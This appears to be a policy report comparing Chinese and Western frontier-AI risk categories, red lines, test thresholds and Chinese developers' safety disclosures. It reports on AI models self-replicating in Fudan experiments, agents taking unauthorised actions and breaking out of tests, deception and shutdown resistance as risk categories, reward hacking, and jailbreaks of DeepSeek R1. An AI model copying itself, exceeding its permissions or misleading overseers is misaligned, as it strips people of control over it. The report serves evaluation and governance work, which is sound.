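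Two lists are easier to match if each entry is split into three parts: who or what causes the harm, what the model contributes, and what the harm is. In TC260's warning about terrorists, a human attacker causes the harm, the model contributes knowledge, and the harm is an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The EU's CBRN category shares all three. A match is close if the same test would give both sides useful evidence about the risk. It is partial if the test would miss a large part of what one side worries about, or if one side treats the subject as a risk in itself and the other as something that makes other risks worse. An entry has no match if the other side's list has nothing comparable.

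| Risk | TC260's framework | EU code's four risks | Western developers' frameworks | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (2.0) | CBRN | Anthropic, DeepMind: CBRN; OpenAI: biological and chemical | Close, except for missiles |
| Cyber offence | Easier attacks, outdated defences, attacks that agents start themselves (3.0) | Cyber offence | OpenAI, DeepMind | Close |
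| Loss of control: deception, resisting shutdown | Model behaviour that departs from expectations (3.0) | Loss of control | DeepMind: misalignment; OpenAI, Anthropic: AI that accelerates AI research | Close |
| Loss of control: everyday agent failures | Excessive permissions, misunderstood instructions, corrupted memory (3.0) | Covered only if people can no longer reliably direct or stop the model | No separate category | Partial |
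| Manipulation | Cognitive risks (1.0); emotional dependence on human-like machines (3.0) | Harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers | DeepMind | Partial |
| Content and ideology | Illegal output (3.0) | None | None | No match |
| Open-source misuse | "Malicious models", inherited flaws (2.0); removal of safeguards (3.0) | Makes the four risks worse | No separate category | Partial |
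| Employment | Falling demand for traditional labour (2.0) | None | None | No match |

**CBRN.** A test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus would fit both the Chinese and Western lists. A test of whether it can help design a missile would fit only the Chinese list, because the EU category covers a weapon's harmful material, not missiles in general. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are in the Western abbreviation but missing from the Chinese phrase. These gaps are small enough to handle by listing each type of weapon instead of using the abbreviation.

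**Cyber offence.** Both sides worry that AI will let unskilled people carry out complex attacks. TC260 puts a second danger under the same heading, that an agent given a legitimate task decides on its own to complete it by attacking a computer system. A Western tester would probably report this as loss of control, so the two sides could run nearly identical tests and file the results under different categories.

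TC260 spreads **loss-of-control** risks across all three of its divisions, so a search under one heading would miss most of them. It classes deception and resistance to shutdown as inherent risks, agent failures as application risks, and an AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. The Western categories are unsettled too. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, DeepMind merged its misalignment domain with its AI research domain in April 2026.

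Western developers disagree about whether **manipulation** belongs on a list of frontier risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025. In September, DeepMind added a capability level for models that could change beliefs and behaviour at scale, according to *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*. TC260 is concerned with both emotional dependence on robots and public opinion. Shanghai AI Laboratory's separate tests of persuasion match the DeepMind and EU categories more closely than anything in TC260's list does.

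**Content and ideology.** Western governments and companies also restrict some content, through other laws and usage policies, but they differ more deeply from China on what counts as harmful. A model that accurately describes a banned political movement could fail a Chinese content test and pass every Western one. Rewording the category would not make it a shared one, so a joint assessment would do better to leave it out.

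**Open-source misuse.** The EU and most Western developers treat the release of a model's weights as a factor that changes how likely other harms are. TC260 takes a similar view in places, noting that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for safety rules that outsiders can hardly audit. The two sides could match this category by adding a check to each of the other tests for what happens after someone retrains the model.

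**Employment.** No Chinese or Western capability test directly measures job losses. Western researchers study job losses but generally treat them as separate from frontier safety.

TC260's framework has a counterpart for each of the EU's four risks, although the one for manipulation is only partial. Most of the framework's own entries, however, have no counterpart in the EU's list. Version 3.0 lists 17 inherent risks of models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, and only one of them, behaviour that departs from expectations, corresponds to one of the EU's four. Some of the others, such as hidden instructions and stolen weights, are security weaknesses that Western developers also address. Another is an accusation that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A negotiator who starts from the EU's list and looks for Chinese equivalents will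 overestimate how much the two sides agree.

### Words that mislead

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. TC260's official English title uses "safety", but DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short notice about version 1.0, uses "safety" in its headline and "security" in its summary for the same document. Both words translate the same Chinese term, so the difference is not evidence of two documents or a change in policy. A literal translation into Chinese can also hide a real change in English, such as Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. *Anquan* testing may mean checking for forbidden content, looking for software flaws or measuring a dangerous ability, and the only reliable way to tell which is meant is to look at the harm that the sentence describes.

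"Loss of control" also has several meanings. In version 2.0, TC260 uses it for weapons knowledge that spreads beyond anyone's control, which Western evaluators would call CBRN misuse. The cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026 that list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Neither meaning requires an AI that resists its operators.

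"Systemic risk" has more than one meaning even in English. The EU code lists four systemic risks, which include weapons and cyberattacks but not employment. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio uses the term for effects on jobs, intellectual property and the information people rely on, according to Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026).

Some differences exist only in translation. The English contents page of version 3.0 uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for the third division, although the Chinese word is the same. Summaries can also mix up the versions. Geopolitechs describes derivative risks as part of the 2024 framework, while SESEC and Wen both date them to 2025. A mapping should therefore record the version, section number and original Chinese phrase for every entry, so that the other side can correct mistakes.

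### Does a shared label mean a shared priority?

Two governments can list the same risk but put very different amounts of effort into addressing it. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 and concluded that control of politically sensitive content remained the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The test used in compulsory registration supports their view, because it covers content in detail but leaves out weapons and loss of control.

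The evidence on loss of control has changed quickly. In a report that AI Safety in China summarised, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term. It did not dismiss the possible harm, so the ranking could rise if loss of control began to look more likely.

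In the summer of 2026, American developers' models broke out of their tests. That September, Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator listed five AI risks, according to the state broadcaster's CCTV News. Extreme loss of control came second, in the same item as AI's growing ability to find software vulnerabilities. The order alone does not prove a ranking, but Wang's call for a high level of vigilance is stronger than the think tank's assessment. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP article in Gulf News, reports a judgement that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns.

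China's leader, Xi Jinping, also said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes him calling for better measures to prevent loss of control, and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, TC260 used almost the same words in version 3.0. Chinese officials now have political cover to discuss the risk with foreigners.

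It is less clear that they want the same tests. After the release of version 3.0, state media asked Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, about gaps in China's compliance testing. In the interview, published as CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang named contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, but did not mention tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. TC260 also still describes the promotion of AI innovation as its first priority. High-level concern about loss of control is evidence of interest, but a rule requiring companies to test for it would be stronger evidence.

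Cyber offence has strong support as a risk category on both sides, partly because each sees the other's models as a threat. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he also warned that hostile uses of AI could threaten political, institutional and ideological security. Western officials share the concern about infrastructure but would not usually put ideological security in the same category. Fear of a rival's cyber abilities also makes governments less willing to share their own test results, so a shared priority does not necessarily make cooperation easier.

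Biology is the clearest case of Chinese and Western categories sharing a label but reflecting different priorities. Wang Lihong's warning about biology and genetics concerned breaches of research ethics, not weapons. China's November 2025 arms control white paper warns about combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, but AI Safety in China found that it did not address AI's role in biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, or in cyber misuse.

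Some Chinese experts give these dangers more weight. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examine what highly capable models could offer terrorists and whether China and the United States can contain the risk. One essay covers differences in how people perceive that risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already run biological tests, so a Western evaluator could find competent partners for a joint study. The evaluator would probably still have to persuade Chinese officials that the study is about weapons and should be a high priority.

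## Turning red lines into test criteria

Chinese and Western scientists have signed several joint statements on what AI systems must never do or be able to do. These red lines overlap with risk categories that both sides already recognise, but none comes with a test result that would show a model had crossed it. A tester needs to know what to measure, how hard to try to elicit it and which score should stop a release.

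### What the scientists signed

On 10 and 11 March 2024, researchers met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts' announcement, names three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the participants: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The signatories listed on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page also include the chief executive of Zhipu AI, the developer now called Z.AI, and ByteDance's head of research. They agreed on five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

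- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve this and help.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
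- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a model from having certain abilities, so a model could cross them in a capability assessment without ever causing harm. Testing the line on power requires evidence about how a model tends to behave, because that line forbids conduct.

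Later dialogues focused more on proving compliance than on adding prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agreed in Venice in 2024, called for developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. In Shanghai in July 2025, Bengio, Hinton and Yao signed again, joined by the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. They called for red lines on AI behaviour that every country could verify, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The London declaration of 2026 concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities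 within a year. They also asked for better evaluation capacity.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines drew a wider group, with more than 200 signatories by its launch at the United Nations in September 2025, according to CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign now lists over 300, including Yao, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed as organisations. The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

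The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not itself forbid anything specific. Its organisers give examples on the website, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch or releasing systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation, but they endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

### Seven decisions

Converting a red line into a test criterion requires seven decisions. The table applies them to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Its budget and thresholds are examples, not proposals from any developer or government.

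| Step | What the parties decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Who causes what harm, and how much | An AI agent attacks a company without human help and causes over $1 billion in damage |
| Ability needed | What the model must be able to do | Complete every stage of an intrusion by itself |
| Observable indicator | What a tester can see and count | The agent reaches the final objective |
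| Test | Where and how to look for it | An isolated, simulated company network that the model has not seen before |
| Elicitation level | How hard to try | A version without refusals, good tools and 100 million tokens per run |
| Threshold | Which result counts | Yellow line: half of the stages in any run. Red line: one complete success in 60 runs |
| Response | What happens next | Yellow: stronger safeguards and a staged release. Red: no release until a retest |

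The phrase "serious financial losses" needs a figure before anyone can test for it. One option is the threshold in California's frontier AI law, more than $1 billion in damage, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses as a benchmark. The scenario also has to connect the model to the damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard (a model with a dangerous ability) from the event (an attack) and its consequence (the losses). A laboratory can safely test only for the hazard, so its result means little without an explanation of how the ability would lead to the losses.

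Many attacks require the attacker to complete several stages. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage, given success at the stages before it. A model that completes each of five stages 80% of the time finishes the whole attack in only about 33% of attempts (0.8⁵). High scores on separate exercises can therefore exaggerate what a model can do alone. However, a criminal could take over at the one stage where the model fails, so a model judged unable to carry out an attack autonomously may still help someone complete one.

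If the criteria don't state an elicitation level, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another. The budget in the table is 100 million tokens, twice the amount at which models were still improving in the British institute's hacking exercises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the last two steps as an "if-then" relationship. If measured risk reaches a certain level, the safeguards must also reach a specified level, and if they can't, the developer should pause. Both levels need to be in writing before the test begins, because a developer who has already seen the score can set the threshold just above it.

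Someone also needs the power to carry out the response. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed that China's State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. Zhou wants strict triggers to prevent abuse of that power, and a threshold agreed in advance could be one of them.

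### Where to set the number

Anterola and colleagues derive thresholds from expected harm, which is the number of attacks in a year multiplied by their chance of success and the damage from each success. If criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, it adds $25 million, for a total of $45 million.

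The added harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. If releasing the weights openly doubled the added harm from $25 million to $50 million, a $40 million limit would allow the developer to offer the model as an online service but not as a download.

The method makes its assumptions visible, but the inputs are still weak. Anterola and colleagues treat their attack volumes, success rates and release effects as illustrations. They use an estimate of $500 billion for annual global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

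A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding in one run, its chance of failing all 60 independent runs is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. After zero successes in 60 trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 5%.

An attacker whose model succeeds 4.9% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Reducing the upper bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and reducing it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. The red line in the table has the same limitation, since a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 55% chance of not crossing it.

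More trials do nothing to correct poor elicitation, because the calculation covers only the setup that the testers used.

### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, now in version 2.0, is the fullest Chinese attempt to connect red lines to tests and responses. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had suggested its red lines and early-warning yellow lines in 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as an extension of existing safeguard policies such as Anthropic's. A model below the line needs only basic testing, but developers have to provide more rigorous assurance for one above it.

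Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a companion for open-weight models. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set thresholds by weighing four factors:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what controls people use the model;
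- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause the harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible without additional safeguards;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. A threshold that varies by country makes sense for a service offered in only one country, but anyone in either country can download an open model the day it is released.

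Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced team could make it do by retraining it. They also recommend setting a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. Developers can release a green-zone model in full, but they must restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI released the weights last.

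The framework's main weakness as a test criterion is that Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two careful evaluators could look at the same scores and put the model in different zones.

The Shanghai framework and xAI, the American developer of Grok, use different kinds of test criteria for biological risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one of the Shanghai framework's red lines. The framework draws its evidence from capability benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at biological research. In its August 2025 framework, xAI instead set a numerical limit: its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

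A model that has expert knowledge of dangerous viruses but refuses 97% of the restricted questions would pass xAI's test, although its knowledge could put it in the yellow or red zone in Shanghai. A weak model that answers every question, mostly wrongly, would fail xAI's test but might be in the green zone. Negotiators cannot convert the American number into the Chinese line because the number measures a safeguard and the line concerns a capability.

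An auditor with access to xAI's questions could check its number, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied the number to any threat scenario. The Shanghai line describes a harm, but "lowering barriers" needs an amount and a baseline, such as what a novice could achieve with a search engine.

Western developers don't share a single threshold that China could match. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's. Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold and dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

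### Has any model crossed the self-replication line?

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed one of its red lines. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters. The researchers connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told it to replicate itself and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model was running at the end.

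Llama succeeded in five of its ten trials and Qwen in nine. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 19% to 81% for Llama and 56% to nearly 100% for Qwen. The results are weak evidence that Qwen was better at the task, but even one success shows that a model can do it. The Fudan team reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 systems succeeded in a larger study.

The dispute is mostly about whether this counts as replication. The model's files were already on the machine, and the model had permission to use them. The model did not have to steal anything, pay for a computer or hide from anyone. Sceptics see this as routine system administration, whereas the red line is meant to prevent a model from making copies that people cannot find or switch off.

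The literal wording mostly supports the Fudan team. The Beijing signatories forbade AI systems from being able to copy themselves, explicitly including exact copies, and made no exception for easy conditions. But they also wrote "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers had told the models to copy themselves, which looks like approval, but had not assisted them. Whether the models crossed the line therefore depends on how one reads "and", which the signatories surely did not intend.

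Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, published seven months after the Fudan study, put most models in the green zone for self-replication. The two institutions had reached very different conclusions about the same red line, and without a common definition and test setup, neither result could settle whether models had crossed it.

The British institute avoided a single verdict by dividing the ability into parts. In April 2025, it released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, which tests whether a model can:

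- obtain money and computing resources;
- get hold of its own weights;
- set up a working copy on another computer;
- keep the copy running for a long time.

The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in only nine. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they had many of the necessary skills and were improving quickly. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Models have advanced a great deal since early 2025, so the institute's conclusion from that time is weak evidence about current ones.

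The Fudan experiment tested only a simple version of setting up a copy and left out the other three parts, so it is better evidence of crossing a yellow line than a red one. A reasonable criterion would put the yellow line at reliable success on any of the harder parts, and the red line at completing all four parts in realistic conditions without help.

Getting hold of the weights is hardly an obstacle to self-replication for an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their open-weight framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Self-replication is a good reason to reconsider that exclusion.

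Both sets of tests gave the models instructions, so they show what a model can do when asked. Measuring its propensity to copy itself unprompted needs different tests. Models do sometimes exceed their instructions. According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), the British institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber evaluations.

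### Do red lines win signatures because they are vague?

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" let people who disagree about AI sign the same statement. A Chinese official and an American one can both oppose AI that seeks power "unduly" while having different systems in mind. Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might come about. Agreement is also harder to reach on details. Participants in a later round of discussions proposed red lines in seven areas, from loss of control to human rights, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) notes that the specific lines did not have full consensus.

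The Beijing signatories wanted scientists to develop tests for the red lines before there was a meaningful risk of a model crossing them, and they put the burden of proof on developers. They never claimed that their list was ready to use, which is a fair defence of the original statement. But the Fudan dispute broke out before anyone had agreed on the tests, and it shows the problems that delay can cause.

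Vagueness also has causes other than diplomacy. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. No company needed a rival government to sign its framework, yet all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Part of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to connect a test score to an amount of harm.

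National leaders can sometimes agree on a narrow red line. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That line restricts what governments do with AI, so it needs no benchmark or threshold. The lines on replication and cyberattacks are harder to make precise because they limit what a model can do.

Chinese experts now also support thresholds in principle. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), to which CAICT, Alibaba and Tencent staff contributed, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. But Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, argues that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy, and expects disagreement over where to draw red lines to continue. Dong proposes that scientists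 from China, the United States and elsewhere decide which abilities to test and what evidence to require, and that third parties run tests that others can repeat.

Under such an arrangement, the two sides could agree on a test before they agree on how many successes should stop a release. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, and any company could be stricter. If Beijing stopped a model at one success in 60 runs and Washington at three, they would still disagree about the acceptable risk, but each could understand the other's results.

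## Reading what Chinese developers disclose

A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer tests its models against it and acts on the result. Outsiders mostly rely on the developer to tell them about both. Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports on how they build their models but have disclosed much less about dangerous abilities. Two companies went further with releases in the second half of 2026. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for a safety evaluation, and Moonshot AI measured how much it had weakened the hacking ability of a new Kimi model.

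### What the companies have promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that the British and South Korean governments announced. Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to sign, according to SubDepthTech's security blog post *I monitored Chinese AI model for bias* (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

The signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a frontier model and to set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company chooses which risks to assess and which tests to use, and it may withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information.

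The promise to publish is the easiest to check. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from Z.ai. In November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, Z.ai and Concordia AI published an open-weight framework. It only partly fills the gap because its recommendations are for open-weight developers in general, which makes it weaker evidence of what Z.ai itself will do when a model reaches a threshold.

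In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models and try to make them misbehave before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety practices. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to set risk thresholds or to withhold models that exceeded them. A company could arguably meet the testing commitment with the content test it already needs for registration.

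Neither set of commitments has an independent auditor with power over the signatories. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu before release. Evidence of compliance therefore comes mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

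### Six questions to ask

A reader can judge a safety disclosure by asking:

- **Which risks did the tests cover?** "Safety" may refer to forbidden content, false statements or help with weapons.
- **Which version of the model did they cover?** A result for a company's online service, with its filters switched on, may not apply to the weights that people download.
- **Who ran the tests?** An outside tester is more credible if the developer cannot edit or suppress the findings.
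- **How hard did the testers try?** The disclosure should give the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts.
- **What was the threshold?** The developer should have set it before seeing the score.
- **What effect did the result have on the release?** The developer might have delayed the model, changed it, restricted access to it or done nothing.

It is easy to overlook which version of a model was tested, because developers update their models so often. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3 but far more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model's skills and behaviour. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The joint government test of K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*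 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) therefore reveals little about K3.1 Pro.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

In September 2025, the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous that January. DeepSeek expanded its account of the model's safety after comments from peer reviewers. It tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own, which covered 28 kinds of harmful content and were split evenly between Chinese and English. It also tested the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

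DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that the filter on its online service made R1 safer. It also warned that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that others could remove the model's protections by retraining the public weights.

This was candid for a company reporting on its own product, and the separate results with and without the filter are useful. But the tests measured R1's safeguards, not whether it could help someone grow a virus or break into a network. DeepSeek also compared R1 with rival models without setting a threshold, and the paper came out eight months after the weights became public.

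DeepSeek's V4 was tested much better, in an assessment the company commissioned from Concordia AI, although the findings probably came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek has also worked on how agents behave. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on how the company mitigates reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. This information is relevant to a model's propensities, but it cannot replace a test of its capabilities.

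Alibaba has disclosed less, although its Qwen models have more downloads than any others. Its May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 gives many scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and languages but none for dangerous abilities. That September, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that detect unsafe prompts and answers. These can help companies build products on Qwen, but they do not show what Qwen models can do without them, and a malicious user can leave them out.

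ChinAI reported that CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models included Qwen, so Alibaba's models have had at least some outside testing. Readers still have very little evidence about whether Alibaba would delay a dangerous model.

### Z.ai's filings and staged release

Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings gave outsiders a new view of how they talk about safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. Companies have more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in a blog post, because Hong Kong law makes them liable for untrue statements in a prospectus. But a prospectus is written for investors, so while it may identify who is responsible for safety and which regulations worry the company, it is unlikely to describe a test protocol.

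The launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 provided more direct evidence. The model used the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed its gains, including in finding and exploiting software flaws, to post-training. The company offered the model to users immediately but said it would release the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

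Holding back the weights was a sensible precaution because releasing them was the last step, and Z.ai could not undo it. During those two weeks, the company could still block a user, add a filter or change its plans. However, it had announced the length of the delay before the evaluation was finished, and it is unclear whether it would have extended the delay if the partners had found a serious problem on the thirteenth day. Outsiders need to know what the partners found, and which result would have led to a longer delay, before they can tell whether the evaluation could have affected the release.

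Z.ai also had commercial reasons to publicise the model's hacking ability. It told reporters that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A new disclosure site credited GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders.

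These marketing claims can still be useful evidence. A company selling a security tool has a strong reason to draw out the model's full ability, as a capability assessment should, while a company reporting a risk has an incentive to score low. But the total of 2,400 flaws covers several GLM models, so it can't be treated as a result for GLM-5.3. Evaluators would also need to know how many false alarms the models raised and how much human experts helped them.

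People can start using a model before the company that developed it identifies it. A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Anyone who tested Ox Alpha before then would not have known whose model it was.

### Moonshot's limits on hacking

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, it described the most informative safety experiment in the disclosures considered here. The company had noticed that its models became better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from being scored on its attempts. Moonshot removed both from the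 training of the model it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

It then compared the release model with a similar version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had to make the program run code of the model's choosing with the usual protections switched on. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81%.

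The cuts to the training data lowered the share of tasks the model completed from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. K3 completed 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). This is evidence that filtering the training data has an effect but is not enough to make a strong coding model a weak hacker. Neither score is for a filtered model that was later retrained on the missing material, which would be an obvious step for an attacker who had the weights.

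Moonshot's disclosure on elicitation is better than most because it includes the number of attempts, which can change a score greatly. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solved 81% of tasks within three attempts would solve about 43% on one attempt and more than 99% within ten. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the score after ten attempts would be lower than this estimate, but a determined attacker would probably still do better than 81%.

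According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot also aims not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company judged that K3.1 Pro met this aim because the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

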